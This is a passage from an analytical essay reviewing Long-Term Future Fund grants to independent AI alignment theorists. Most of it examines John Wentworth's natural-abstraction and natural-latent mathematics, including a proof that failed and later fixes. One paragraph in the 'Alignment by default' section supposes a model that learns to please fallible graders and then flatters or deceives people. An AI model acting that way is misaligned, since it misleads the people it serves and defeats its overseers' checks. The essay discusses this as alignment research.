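|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner, 2019 | Habryka | Unlikely to help with the core problems | Alignment researchers he trusted | EA Funds, April 2019 |
| Kunapuli and Srinivasan, 2019 | Zhu | Promising | MIRI researchers, who were to assess the work later | EA Funds, April 2019 |
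| Girardo, 2019 | Zhu | Very promising | A MIRI researcher; MIRI was also to assess the work | EA Funds, April 2019 |
| Wentworth, 2019 | Habryka | Not stated | MIRI and other alignment researchers | Habryka, November 2019 |
| Daniel Demski, 2019 | Habryka | Not stated | People at MIRI and other researchers | Habryka, November 2019 |
| Kosoy, 2020 | Habryka | Exciting, though he didn't fully understand it | Researchers at MIRI and FHI, and independent researchers | Long-Term Future Fund, November 2020 |
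| Ngo, 2020 | Bergal | Agreed with his case for it | None | Long-Term Future Fund, November 2020 |
| Wentworth, 2021 | Hubinger | Very exciting | Garrabrant and Abram Demski | Long-Term Future Fund, May 2021 |
| Shimi, 2021 | Gleave | Promising | None | Long-Term Future Fund, May 2021 |
| Turner, 2021 | Habryka | Sceptical, but more open than before | Several other researchers | Long-Term Future Fund, May 2021 |
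| Flint, 2021 | Habryka | Among the best by independent researchers | None | Bergal and colleagues, July 2021 |
| Collman, 2021 | Gleave | Significant potential | None | Bergal and colleagues, July 2021 |

### Was MIRI an independent check?

In seven of the 13 grants, a manager relied on MIRI researchers or expected to rely on them later. Hubinger's reason was sensible, since few people understood agent foundations and many of those who did worked at MIRI. Someone there could tell whether a proof was right, a definition had an obvious counterexample, or an idea was ten years old. A typical machine learning professor probably couldn't have done this without weeks of reading.

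But a manager also needed to know whether the theory of agents would ever help anyone build a safer system. MIRI's researchers weren't independent judges of that, since they had bet their careers on the answer being yes. They could tell who did the theory well, but even if they were completely honest, a manager would also want an outside opinion on whether it would help with safety.

Wentworth and Daniel Demski had both taken part in MIRI's summer programme before their first grants, so some of the people recommending them had met them while hosting it. Fallshaw, who chaired the fund until July 2019, worked for MIRI. The fund also gave MIRI $50,000 in April 2019. Habryka argued for that grant partly on the grounds that MIRI's core staff had worked on alignment when it brought them neither money nor status. He took this as a sign of integrity, and as a reason to think that MIRI would often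 be right even when he couldn't see why. Working for years without reward is good evidence that people are sincere, but weaker evidence that they have chosen the right problem.

Zhu planned for MIRI researchers to assess the quality of the work by Kunapuli, Srinivasan and Girardo. He gave nearly the same reasons for funding all three: their research directions were promising, and he learned a lot about AI safety every time he talked to them. So the later assessment would have been the main outside check. EA Funds noted in September 2020 that Zhu had left the fund early that year. The fund's donors couldn't learn the result of any MIRI assessment from the later payout reports, which don't mention the three theorists.

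The fund sometimes asked outsiders to review applications. For its first anonymous grant, in 2020, it asked Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher with no connection to the fund, because donors couldn't see who was getting the money. For an anonymous grant in 2021, it asked Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI. Neither reviewer needed to know the applicant's mathematics as well as MIRI would have. A similar reviewer for Wentworth or Kosoy could at least have said whether they found the route from the theory to a real system plausible. The write-ups mention no such reviewer. The closest equivalent was Kosoy's references, some of which came from FHI and independent researchers.

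### Why pay for the hardest problems?

Many of these grants rested on a more general belief that somebody had to do the theory, however long it took. Habryka set out this belief in 2019 when he explained the grant to MIRI. He thought its researchers were trying to do for intelligent agents what Alan Turing did for computation and Claude Shannon for information, and that a basic theory was plausibly necessary for building artificial general intelligence that would be good for humanity.

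If the theory is necessary, a long wait for it isn't much of an objection, since no quicker route exists, though it could still arrive too late. But Habryka claimed only that the theory was plausibly necessary, and his evidence of progress was modest. MIRI had found an algorithm that could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone had proved them. This surprised him and made him less pessimistic about MIRI's methods, but he wasn't sure the result would be useful for further theory and had no confidence about how fast MIRI was progressing.

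In Bergal and colleagues' July 2021 report, Habryka argued for funding Alex Flint, who studied the assumptions that people in AI safety make without noticing. Habryka thought Flint was good at finding the essential part of a vague problem. He feared that if nobody funded such work, researchers would gradually replace the hard problems of alignment with easier ones, because easier problems bring quicker progress and more prestige.

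This danger is real, but it is an awkward argument for a funder to rely on. Suppose two theorists have each worked for three years without a result, one because they are sticking with the hard problem and the other because they are lost. On Habryka's argument, slow progress doesn't count against the first, but a manager may not be able to tell from the applications which is which. In Flint's case, Habryka had better evidence than slow progress, since he had read Flint's posts and found them clarifying. He even said that Flint sometimes lost something important when he simplified a problem, and that noticing the loss was useful.

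Habryka wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report that people thinking about alignment often found the problems too big and ill-defined to make progress on. He thought this held the field back much more than a lack of recruits did, because new researchers struggled to find anything to contribute. The grant to Logan Strohl was an attempt to help people who were stuck in this way. Strohl had worked at the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches thinking skills, and wanted $80,000 to develop their own method of patient observation.

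Habryka thought the project would probably produce little of value. He recommended it because there was some chance that it would help many future researchers in a way that few other projects could. He was more open about this hits-based reasoning than fund managers were in most of the write-ups. The project is also a very indirect way to make AI safer. The method has to work, researchers have to take it up, they have to use it to solve something they otherwise wouldn't have, and developers have to use the solution. Still, people can check the first two steps within a year or two by asking the researchers. In spring 2021 Strohl had published only the first post of a planned series, so Habryka relied largely on references and on his experience that a related technique, Eugene Gendlin's "Focusing", had helped many people in the field.

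### Doubts about working alone

Gleave was wary of work outside institutions, so he set a fairly high bar for long independent research. Adam Shimi met it in 2021 with an application for $60,000 for a year. Gleave gave three reasons. Shimi had learned to do research during his doctorate and needed less supervision than most. Hubinger was informally mentoring him for about an hour a week, which would provide some accountability and another perspective. (Hubinger therefore stayed out of the final discussion and the vote.) Shimi also wanted a job at an organisation in the long run but had found it hard to get one during the pandemic.

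All three reasons are about the risks of working alone, and the last one makes the grant partly a bridge to a job. Gleave assessed the research separately. Shimi wanted to formalise goal-directedness, or define precisely what it means for a system to have a goal. Gleave doubted that he or anyone else would find a definition everybody accepted. But he thought that attempts would still be useful because they would bring hidden assumptions to the surface and eventually lead to a clearer classification of what people mean by the term. He also liked Shimi's literature review on goal-directedness.

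Gleave's main worry was Shimi's track record. Shimi's publications in distributed computing had only six citations in total, though one had appeared at what Gleave understood to be a leading conference in the field. His work in AI safety was recent. Gleave didn't know distributed computing well enough to judge the papers, so he relied mostly on Shimi's newer writing about AI.

In the same report, Daniel Eth, another guest manager, discussed the dangers of long independent research more fully when writing about the fund's third grant to Tegan McCaslin. She studied how AI might develop and what evolution can teach us about it. Her work isn't alignment theory, but Eth said he was describing the dangers partly for the sake of other independent researchers.

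He worried most that the research could become detached from the field's actual concerns and end up with almost no value. He also worried about weak feedback, both on particular projects and on the researcher's skills. He thought independent work gets less attention than equally good work from an organisation, because no network of colleagues passes it around. In his view, McCaslin had avoided the first danger, but her research was less well known than it deserved to be. To get more feedback and attention, he recommended publishing more unfinished work, so that more people would see it and might reply.

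The theorists whose grants the fund renewed were already doing this. Wentworth, Turner and Kosoy all posted a great deal on the AI Alignment Forum, and the managers used both the posts and the replies as evidence. The remedy works less well against detachment, though, because most people who reply to a post on agent foundations are already interested in the subject. A theorist can get lively feedback every week from readers who share the same mistaken assumption, and neither the theorist nor a manager counting thoughtful comments would notice the mistake. An occasional reader from outside that group would help.

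Detachment is also hard to define in alignment theory. McCaslin's field had fairly recognisable questions, such as how much computation evolution used to produce intelligence. Alignment theorists haven't agreed on theirs, so someone who seems detached may be working on something irrelevant or may have seen something the others missed. Eth's warning is still useful, but it gives a manager less guidance in alignment theory.

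### Short grants for long problems

The theorists' problems could easily take a decade to solve, so at each renewal the managers had to judge them on what they could plausibly show after six or twelve months. The managers looked at posts, references, signs that other researchers had learned something, and clear explanations. In September 2020, for instance, Habryka praised the effort Turner had put into making his ideas easy to follow. He said researchers often leave their ideas in a clumsy form, which makes things harder for everyone who comes later.

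These are reasonable signs to look for, but they are also signs of a good writer. A theorist whose best work is a notebook full of failed definitions would do badly on them. The renewals could even encourage the substitution Habryka worried about in Flint's write-up, since someone with six months of funding has a reason to choose a problem that will yield a decent post in five months.

The managers examined some renewals much more closely than others. They expected more of McCaslin with each of her three grants. Habryka recommended the first, in April 2019, mainly to give her time to find a good position, and wrote that if she wanted to continue alone after six months he would need to read much more of her work. By November she had testimonials and two early drafts. By the 2021 grant, Eth had read a finished report and skimmed a draft of another. For Turner's third grant, by contrast, Habryka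 did little new investigation because he had examined the first two closely and the case seemed much the same. This saved time, and nothing in Turner's record suggests that it was a mistake, but it meant that the fund examined his work most closely when there was the least of it.

Managers also disagreed about what to expect from a theorist after a few years. Hubinger, with his idea of tenure, would keep supporting people with a good record even when he didn't find their current work convincing. Gleave, renewing Joe Collman's grant in July 2021, wanted to see concrete output next time. Collman had found a new problem with AI safety via debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. He also had an idea for a better version, but Gleave couldn't fully assess it without a detailed write-up. In principle one fund could give tenure to people who had earned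 it and ask everyone else for results, but the managers never published a rule for when someone moved from one group to the other.

The fund could instead have started people off and let larger funders take over. In the comments on his November 2019 report, Habryka described the fund supporting a project until it had shown enough for Open Philanthropy and others to evaluate it more easily. But he was talking about projects that grow into organisations. A theorist working alone doesn't become a larger project after two years, and few large funders were looking for lone theorists. Kosoy came closest to a handover, with MIRI paying half of her stipend from 2023.

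The fund used instalments for at least one other grant. In 2021 a committee agreed to pay Josh Jacobson, who was researching practical ways to improve people's productivity and safety, up to $106,000 in two halves, the second only after a satisfactory progress report at six months. The fund's share was half of each payment. A similar arrangement could have given a theorist a longer commitment, with a checkpoint in the middle, without a new application. The published reasons for the 13 grants describe no such instalments.

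### The missing dates

The managers did sometimes explain how a theory might be useful, as Zhu did when making the case for Srinivasan. Zhu argued that developers judge what a system can do partly by intuition, and will be tempted to judge generously if they are racing competitors. Srinivasan wanted to replace intuition with proof. For example, AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, can't plan a takeover because it can only represent board patterns and sequences of moves. Srinivasan hoped to make claims like this provable for future systems. The route from theory to use is fairly clear, but Zhu didn't say how long the mathematics might take or what would show that it was working.

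None of the 13 write-ups gives a date for when the work might become useful. The closest is "eventually", which Gleave wrote about Shimi and Hubinger wrote about Reber's project. Hubinger also wrote that a competition to better measure human happiness might be useful to alignment "at some point down the road".

Managers sometimes made numerical forecasts. Gleave once supported a doctoral student at Oxford whose research had so far had little to do with AI safety. He put the chance that the student wouldn't move to more relevant work within three years at around 25%, and said that he would regret the grant in that case. In the same report, Bergal quoted two researchers at Cambridge who expected that their effort to shape the lessons of COVID-19 would take ten years or more, and the fund paid for their research assistant. Readers could later check Gleave's forecast, but they had nothing similar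 for Wentworth, Turner or Kosoy.

In the round that funded Kosoy, the fund also offered up to $55,000 to David Bernard, an economics doctoral student who wanted to test how well people can forecast the effects of an action over one to twenty years. Bernard's application noted that forecasts about world events quickly become less accurate over three to five years. Habryka called the problem important and said existing research left it very unclear how to forecast anything more than five years ahead. If so, any date for the payoff of Kosoy's theory would have been close to a guess. The managers could reasonably have given this as a reason for not estimating one, but they didn't.

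But a manager who can't say when research will pay off can still say what should happen first. Habryka described Kosoy's research as a trailhead that could open more avenues of research. He could have added that by the end of the grant he hoped to see, for example, two other people working on one of those avenues, or someone able to explain the agenda to him. In 2023 he said he was still looking for someone who could explain it.

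## What came of the grants for work on natural abstractions?

The fund's grants to John Wentworth helped pay for a mathematical theory of when two minds that think differently must still share a concept. The central theorem is short and has held up. But Wentworth doesn't yet have a tool for finding such concepts in real systems, which is what his 2021 grant was for, and nobody has used the theory to make an AI system safer.

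### Abstraction as what still matters far away

In 2019 Wentworth proposed building a theory of abstraction for embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of their own environment. Such an agent can't model its whole world, so it has to think in summaries such as "tree" or "temperature", and Wentworth wanted to know what makes some summaries better than others. According to Habryka, Wentworth planned to use real-world systems for "a tight feedback loop". A good definition of abstraction should give sensible results for a gas or an electronic circuit, and a theorist can check that without waiting for advanced AI.

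His standard example is a box of gas, which he used again in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, the latest of the accounts of his work that he publishes around the end of each year. The molecules collide constantly, and each collision multiplies any uncertainty about their speeds. No observer knows the speeds perfectly, so knowledge of individual molecules soon becomes useless for prediction. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box remain useful, because collisions can't change them. This limit comes from the gas itself, so a human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to rely on the same few numbers.

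On this view, an abstraction is the information about one part of the world that still matters far away or much later. The natural abstraction hypothesis extends this idea from gases to everything else. If most of the detail about trees, cars and people also stops mattering at a distance, any mind that predicts them well should end up with roughly the concepts we have. Hardly anyone would dispute that temperature is a natural abstraction, but extending the idea to friendship is a big step, because there is no equation for working out which information about it still matters at a distance.

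Wentworth cares about abstraction partly because he wants to understand agents. In the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he discussed how E. coli bacteria find sugar and what it means for a financial market to be an agent. Answering such questions requires deciding which part of a bacterium or market is its goal and which is its model of the world. "Goal" is itself a high-level description of many molecules or trades, so a theory of agents first needs a theory of high-level descriptions.

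### Alignment by default

"Alignment By Default", the post Hubinger admired when he recommended Wentworth's 2021 grant, connects these ideas to AI safety. Developers first train a model to predict an enormous amount of data, much of it about people. Human values help to predict what people do, so if those values are a natural abstraction, the model will learn them. They then train it on a much smaller set of examples of good behaviour. Picking out a concept the model already has takes far less data than teaching it a new one, so this second round of training may tie the model's behaviour to its existing concept of human values without anyone having to define them.

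The weak point is that even if the hypothesis is true, and the model therefore contains the concept developers want, training may select a similar one instead. A model that predicts people well will have several concepts that fit the examples: what people want, what they say they want, and what the person grading the model will approve of. If the graders sometimes make mistakes, the last fits best. A model that adopted it would do well in training and then flatter or deceive people whenever that earned approval. Charlie Steiner, another of the fund's grantees, complained in 2022 that there are too many natural abstractions, in a post listed in GreaterWrong's *Natural abstraction*.

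A reader of Wentworth's 2025 account made a different objection, that concepts like love, humour and perhaps consciousness may depend on how human minds work. An AI with a different kind of mind might find them no more natural than we find a bat's sense of echoes. The way people's values change as they reflect probably depends on how human minds work too. On this view, the hypothesis could be right about gases and trees but wrong about the human concepts and values that matter most for alignment.

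### What the 2021 project delivered

The Long-Term Future Fund called the hypothesis an empirical claim when it paid Wentworth to test it. He planned to simulate physical systems, compute which information about one part was still relevant to distant parts, and check whether a short summary could capture that information. He could then compare these summaries with the quantities that people use. With a good enough tool, a researcher could enter a description of any system and get its abstractions.

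The grants produced mostly theory. The best-known result of 2021 is the Telephone Theorem, named after the game in which players whisper a message along a line. It describes a system made of layers, each of which affects only the next. No layer can pass on more information about the starting point than it received, so the amount can only fall or stay level. Since it can't fall below zero, it must eventually level off. From there on, each layer passes on everything it has about the start. Some feature of each layer must therefore match a feature of the next, so whatever information travels a long way must be approximately conserved, as energy is in a gas.

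The theorem doesn't show that the surviving information is small or resembles a human concept. For example, a hard disk sent by post conserves every file on it. To conclude that conserved information is what people would call an abstraction, Wentworth also needs the claim that most detail in the world is lost, as molecular speeds are, rather than preserved like files on a disk. That is plausible, but it's a claim about the physical world, and the 2021 grant was supposed to test it.

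Wentworth's *Abstractions as Redundant Information* defines abstractions through repeated resampling. Imagine a collection of genomes from many members of a species, in which one genome is replaced by a new one generated using only the information in the others. In most places the others all agree, so the replacement will match them there, and where 10% of them carry a mutation, it will carry it about 10% of the time. If this is repeated many times, with a different genome replaced each time, the quirks of individual genomes disappear and what they share remains, which is close to what biologists mean by the genome of a species. The method works on any collection of variables, so in principle it can be used to compute abstractions as well as define them.

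In March 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review of the theory. They separated the claim that most minds learn similar abstractions from the claim that these abstractions consist of redundant information, and found that the theorems gave little support to the first. The proofs also relied on idealised limits, and nobody had shown that the results held approximately in finite, messy systems. The reviewers asked for clearer definitions and more experiments. Their criticism of the limits was fair. *Natural Latents: The Math*, Wentworth's next piece of mathematics, acknowledged in late 2023 that a way to handle approximation had been a major missing piece. The new mathematics was the main reply to the review, but it did not address the lack of experiments.

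### Natural latents

Two people can predict everything equally well and still think about it in completely different terms. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem famous, and it is a serious one for alignment because an AI could match our predictions without having any of our concepts. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell worked out exactly when one side can be sure that its concept translates into the other's terms. The paper acknowledges support from the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

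Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world that both sides can observe, such as two chunks of a gas. Let L be a latent, a variable that someone's model uses to explain the observations. L is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) · P(X₂ | L)

Redundancy: L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂

Mediation means that once you know L, knowing X₁ gives you no more information about X₂. Redundancy means you can work out L from either X₁ or X₂ alone. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, because you can see the colour in any one patch. But it doesn't mediate between them, because neighbouring patches also share the curve of the frame and the light. Temperature meets both conditions for two well-separated chunks of gas, because you can work it out from either chunk and the chunks share no other information.

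In practice the conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure how far redundancy fails by H(L | X₁), the uncertainty about L that remains after seeing X₁, and by H(L | X₂). Both are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

Most of the theory rests on one theorem. If M is any variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂, and L is any variable that can be computed both from X₁ alone, as f₁(X₁), and from X₂ alone, as f₂(X₂), then M determines L. The exact case has a short proof. Because M mediates, X₁ and X₂ are independent given any value of M, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Both of these equal L, so L is independent of itself, which is possible only if L is constant. Each value of M therefore allows only one value of L.

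Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each has a latent that fully explains how X₁ and X₂ are connected. If Alice's latent is natural, the theorem implies that it is a function of Bob's. She can be sure of this without knowing anything about how Bob thinks.

Alice can't get the guarantee any other way. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since once you know X₁, seeing it again tells you nothing new about X₂. He could also use X₂. If Alice's latent has to be a function of anything Bob might choose, she must be able to compute it from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is redundancy. So among concepts that explain the connection between X₁ and X₂, only the natural ones are certain to translate.

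Wentworth and Lorell also apply this to changes in scientific theories. General relativity, for example, contains Newton's gravity as a special case. If a scientist's concept is a natural latent over some observations, it will carry over to any later theory that predicts those observations equally well and explains how they are connected. An AI that understands the world better than its makers is in a similar position to the later theory, and its makers would like it to keep their concepts.

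### A coin flipped in two batches

A coin comes from a box in which half the coins land heads 30% of the time and the other half 70%. Someone flips it 100 times, then another 100 times. Let X₁ and X₂ be the two batches and L the coin's bias.

Mediation holds exactly, because the batches are independent once you know the bias. Redundancy nearly holds. You can guess the bias from the first batch by choosing 0.7 if it has more than 50 heads, 0.3 if it has fewer, and either at random if it has exactly 50. A coin with bias 0.3 gives more than 50 heads about 9 times in a million and exactly 50 about 13 times in a million, so you guess wrong about once in 64,000 tries. Seeing the first batch reduces your uncertainty about the bias from one bit to about 0.00006 bits on average. The same is true of the second batch, so the bias is very nearly a natural latent.

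Wentworth and Lorell's bound for the approximate case is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which is about 0.00013 bits here. Anyone whose latent fully explains the connection between the batches therefore knows the bias almost perfectly, even if they have never thought about bias. Bob might believe that the coins come from two factories and only care which factory made this one. Or he might have no theory and simply remember the first batch, in which case he can estimate the bias by counting the heads.

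The example also shows that the result depends heavily on how you divide the world. With ten flips in each batch, the same rule would guess wrong about 10% of the time. With biases of 0.49 and 0.51 and batches of 100, it would guess wrong about 42% of the time, and the bias would be far from a natural latent. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how to split what they see into parts.

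Finding a natural latent is harder when the coin's bias can be any number. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 is flipped in two batches of 1,000. Each batch reveals the bias only to within about 0.03, so you can't recover the exact bias from either one, but you can usually recover whether the coin favours heads. After seeing one batch, the remaining uncertainty about whether the other has more heads than tails is about 0.058 bits, almost all of it from coins close to fair. But which side the coin favours doesn't mediate between the batches, because a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and one that does so 55% of the time both favour heads and give very different batches. A natural latent for this coin would have to be something in between, like the bias rounded to a suitable precision.

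Finally, Bob's concepts may contain Alice's in a form she could never read. Suppose Bob remembers the first batch only in encrypted form. His latent still determines the bias, as the theorem requires, but Alice may never be able to work out the bias without the key. A neural network's internal states aren't encrypted, but they aren't organized for people to read either. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to do the hard work of matching words to latents.

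### A proof that failed, and its replacement

The theorem allows for small errors in the two conditions, but it assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions. Wentworth had hoped that nearly the same predictions would be enough. In June 2024 he published a post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, showing that they are not. If you mix a tiny probability of some very different situation into one agent's model, its predictions hardly change, but its natural latents may no longer match the other agent's. The post doesn't rule out a weaker result. Latents calculated by resampling stay close in the counterexample, and the post gives a general bound for them, which gets worse as the number of variables grows.

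That matters for alignment because no AI will predict exactly what we predict. We want it to agree with us about ordinary things and be more accurate than we are about unusual ones, but the guarantee is weakest for its predictions about rare events.

A bigger problem came up in 2025. The natural latent idea has two versions. In the deterministic version, described above, you can work out L from either part. In the stochastic version, you only need to learn as much about L from one part as you would from both, so L can stay uncertain. A reader explained the difference with a bathroom mirror. The temperature affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether you get goose pimples. If both happen at about the same temperature, then once you have looked at the mirror, checking your skin teaches you nothing more about the temperature, although you still don't know exactly what it is. The temperature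 is a stochastic latent, while "cold enough for fog" is a deterministic one because either sign reveals it.

Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, but deterministic ones give much cleaner guarantees. When Wentworth and Lorell published their *Natural Latents* paper, they called a version they had written a year earlier "mediocre", mainly because it relied on stochastic latents. They wanted to prove that wherever a stochastic latent exists, a deterministic one exists too, with errors of similar size. They offered a $500 bounty for a proof in April 2025 and spent most of the next four months on the problem. In August they announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and they expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on it.

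One step of the proof, which Wentworth and Lorell published separately as *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, was wrong. They claimed that if you take a latent that you can learn about almost equally well from X₁ or X₂, and redraw its value using X₁ alone, the errors grow at most ninefold. About two months later Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, both of whom the fund had paid earlier for other work, found a case where the errors grew more than tenfold. Wentworth and Lorell had shrunk the errors towards zero to use a simpler formula, but the terms they dropped didn't shrink along with the rest. Wentworth and Lorell then found cases where the errors grew without limit. They had seen similar cases before publishing and had attributed them to computer rounding errors.

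They investigated the flaw in the comments under the post, and within a few updates were more than 80% sure that it was fatal to a large part of their theory. That turned out to be too pessimistic. The theorem about Alice and Bob doesn't depend on the faulty step, and a partly manual search found no counterexamples to the wider claim that a deterministic latent exists whenever a stochastic one does. At the end of October, Lorell (2025) proved a version of the resampling step with a different measure of error in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*.

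The change of measure matters because the two divergences treat rare events differently. The original measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra error from predicting with the wrong model, averaged over what really happens. An event that almost never happens barely affects it, even if the wrong model treats that event as common. The counterexamples put nearly all the probability on one outcome, so this measure barely registered the problems in the rare ones. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both models with their average, so a disagreement in either direction counts. But the Kullback–Leibler divergence is more relevant to the argument that minds will converge, which is partly that they save effort by predicting efficiently, because it measures how inefficient the wrong model's predictions are. Lorell wrote that they weren't sure whether to switch everything to the new measure.

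A replacement proof appeared on 11 August 2026, a year after the original. The lack of a counterexample doesn't mean much yet, since the original was refuted after about two months. Still, claims in this field are often too vague to refute, and the original claim was precise enough for two outsiders to refute with a computer algebra program.

### Wentworth's own assessment

Wentworth's yearly accounts show a plan that has changed little and a list of unsolved problems that has become more specific. Earlier versions aimed directly at human values. *The Plan − 2023 Version* starts by clearing up the basic confusions about agency and abstraction, so that interpretability becomes reliable. Researchers would then look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target and point the AI at it. Once the theory of natural latents could handle approximation, Wentworth and Lorell turned to applying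 the theory in 2024, and meant eventually to build a product to get feedback from its users. By the end of 2025 their main focus was theory again.

In the 2025 update, Wentworth calls natural latents a major foothold on the central problem, and arguably the only rigorous one so far. He writes that he and Lorell don't know what the next foothold will look like, but they see two possible approaches.

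One is to study physical systems and ask which abstractions suit them, as with the gas. Wentworth thinks this is the better understood of the two, but he lists several gaps. Natural latents show what information a good summary must contain, but not how to write it down. They may identify the variables in a law, such as pressure and volume, without giving the law. He would also like to know whether there is a deeper reason people draw so many technical descriptions, from circuit diagrams to flow charts, as boxes joined by lines. He also can't yet efficiently generate a realistic low-level state that fits a given high-level description.

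The other approach is to train neural networks with different designs and data on images or video of real physical systems, and look for what they all represent. Ideally, researchers would learn how networks store concepts in general, and could then use a trained network to discover which abstractions exist in the world. Wentworth considers this a much more open problem. He mentions singular learning theory as a probable foundation, but doesn't think it answers the main question. That theory is a branch of statistics that studies how the shape of a learning problem affects what a network learns.

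A reader replied that singular learning theory, in its standard form, describes a learner that considers every possible solution, whereas real training improves a network in small steps. This leaves a gap in the argument for convergence, because a network may never learn a concept that is natural in the exact mathematical sense. For example, two strings of random bits can be linked so that the bits in a hidden set of positions in one add up to an odd number exactly when the bits in a hidden set in the other do. Whether the sum is odd or even is a perfect natural latent, since it can be computed from either string and the strings share nothing else. But hidden rules of this kind are a standard example of what ordinary training can't find in a reasonable time once the hidden set is large.

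Other readers doubted the whole approach. One compared Wentworth to the philosophers Francis Bacon criticised, who looked at a few examples and jumped to a general theory. This reader had studied some linguistics and thought natural latents lump together very different things, such as one particular tree and the category "tree". A second reader thought the work had made some toy cases slightly clearer, and that looking for a formula for good concepts is like looking for a formula for a strong economy. The second reader guessed that at least 10,000 people in history had done as much for our understanding of concepts. The first strongly disagreed with that figure, and ranked Wentworth third among writers on the philosophy of alignment, though lower for his research.

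These objections are about how widely the theory will apply, so they can't be settled by a theorem. The linguist's complaint does suggest a test, though. If natural latents are the right idea, it should be possible to go through a few hundred ordinary words and say what each one is a latent over. The theory's published examples are still mostly gases, dice and coins.

### Do different networks learn the same concepts?

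Wentworth and Lorell argue that concepts converge in practice and that the theory is meant to explain why. Small children learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already share most of the possible meanings with the adults around them. Researchers looking inside neural networks find concepts that people recognise. They can also merge several trained networks into one that works.

Merging is the weakest of this evidence, because the merged models usually started as copies of the same parent and would share most of their internals whether or not the hypothesis is true. The recognisable concepts are better evidence, but researchers tend to notice the concepts they already have, and the networks learned from text and pictures that people made. The children are good evidence about people, but people share a brain design, and the hypothesis is supposed to hold for minds that don't.

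Wentworth and Lorell cite the best-known study comparing different networks, in which Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis" in 2024. Huh's team gave the same inputs to many networks and checked whether items that one network treats as similar are also similar for another. More capable models agreed more, and better language models also agreed more with vision models that had never seen text. However, the agreement between language and vision models reached only about 0.16 on a scale that goes up to 1, and the researchers left open whether that shows deep similarity or large remaining differences.

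In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues at Cornell worked on a problem closer to Wentworth's question. A text embedding model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, and different models produce incompatible lists. The team found a way to translate one model's lists into another's without having the same text in both, which is a bit like learning to translate between two languages from two unrelated piles of books. This works only if the two sets of lists have similar overall shapes. The result is practical evidence that translation between networks can be possible, at least for models that do the same job.

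Neither result tests the natural latent conditions. A shared geometry could come from natural latents or from shared data. The text models were all trained on much the same internet text, and the captions and photographs used to train vision models reflect what people find worth describing. Separating the two explanations would require training networks on data that people had not selected, such as raw recordings of physical systems, and checking whether they still share a geometry. In his 2025 account, Wentworth describes a similar experiment as a way forward.

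Even perfect evidence of this kind would not settle whether the natural abstraction hypothesis helps with alignment, because these studies average over thousands of inputs, most of them ordinary. If two models agreed about dogs, bridges and the weather but disagreed about when a person has really consented to something, the average would barely change. The hypothesis helps with alignment only if the agreement extends to concepts like consent, in unusual situations, for a system more capable than the people checking it. The research on networks therefore makes the general hypothesis more plausible but provides very little evidence about the version that "Alignment By Default" needs.

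### Is anyone using the theory to align AI systems?

No alignment method in use depends on natural latents. Wentworth has one in mind, called "Retarget the Search", which is the last step of his plan. He expects a sufficiently advanced AI to contain a general problem-solving process that takes a goal as its input. If researchers could find that input and read the AI's concepts, they could set the goal to the concept they want. The theory of abstraction is supposed to help them read those concepts by showing what a concept looks like inside a network and when it matches a human one.

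Whether an AI would have such a place is an open question, and Wentworth's readers argued about it at length under the 2025 update. One defended the idea by noting that you can ask yourself what plans you'd make if you had quite different goals, and those plans are nearly as good as your real ones. So at least over short periods, the ability to plan seems to be separate from any particular goal, and someone with access to the planning machinery might be able to redirect it.

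Another reader accepted this for ten minutes but not for fifty years. If someone edited the mind of a clever person on a desert island so that they spent decades on one problem in algebraic number theory, that person would sooner or later ask why they were doing it. Removing their ability to ask would probably also remove the curiosity that makes them good at mathematics. If values are spread throughout a mind in this way, there's no single place to write in a new goal, and being able to read the AI's concepts would be only a small part of the solution.

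The theory also isn't ready for the reading step. Wentworth tells anyone trying to apply the mathematics directly to today's language models that they are probably very confused about it. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* does give a method that can, in principle, compute natural latents researchers don't know in advance, by redrawing each variable once given the others. Wentworth and Lorell also suggested a simple search for stochastic latents in data, which looks for sets of three variables where each one mediates between the other two. Running that search on a network's internal activity would be a much more direct test than comparing geometries, and would bring the work closer to what the fund paid for in 2021.

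Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, estimates that between one and ten full-time researchers work on the agenda, and names four: Wentworth, Lorell, Paul Colognese and Sam Eisenstat. It also lists work on condensation, a separate mathematical theory of concepts, so Wentworth's is no longer the only attempt to define what a concept is.

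## What came of the grants to Alex Turner on side effects and power-seeking?

As a doctoral student, Turner developed a way to penalise an AI agent for its side effects, and then helped prove theorems about when optimal agents seek power. The penalty worked in simulated worlds, but developers have not adopted it for training AI systems. The theorems are correct, but Turner now considers them practically irrelevant to alignment. His career is easier to call a success, since he finished his thesis, moved on to experiments with trained models and later joined Google DeepMind.

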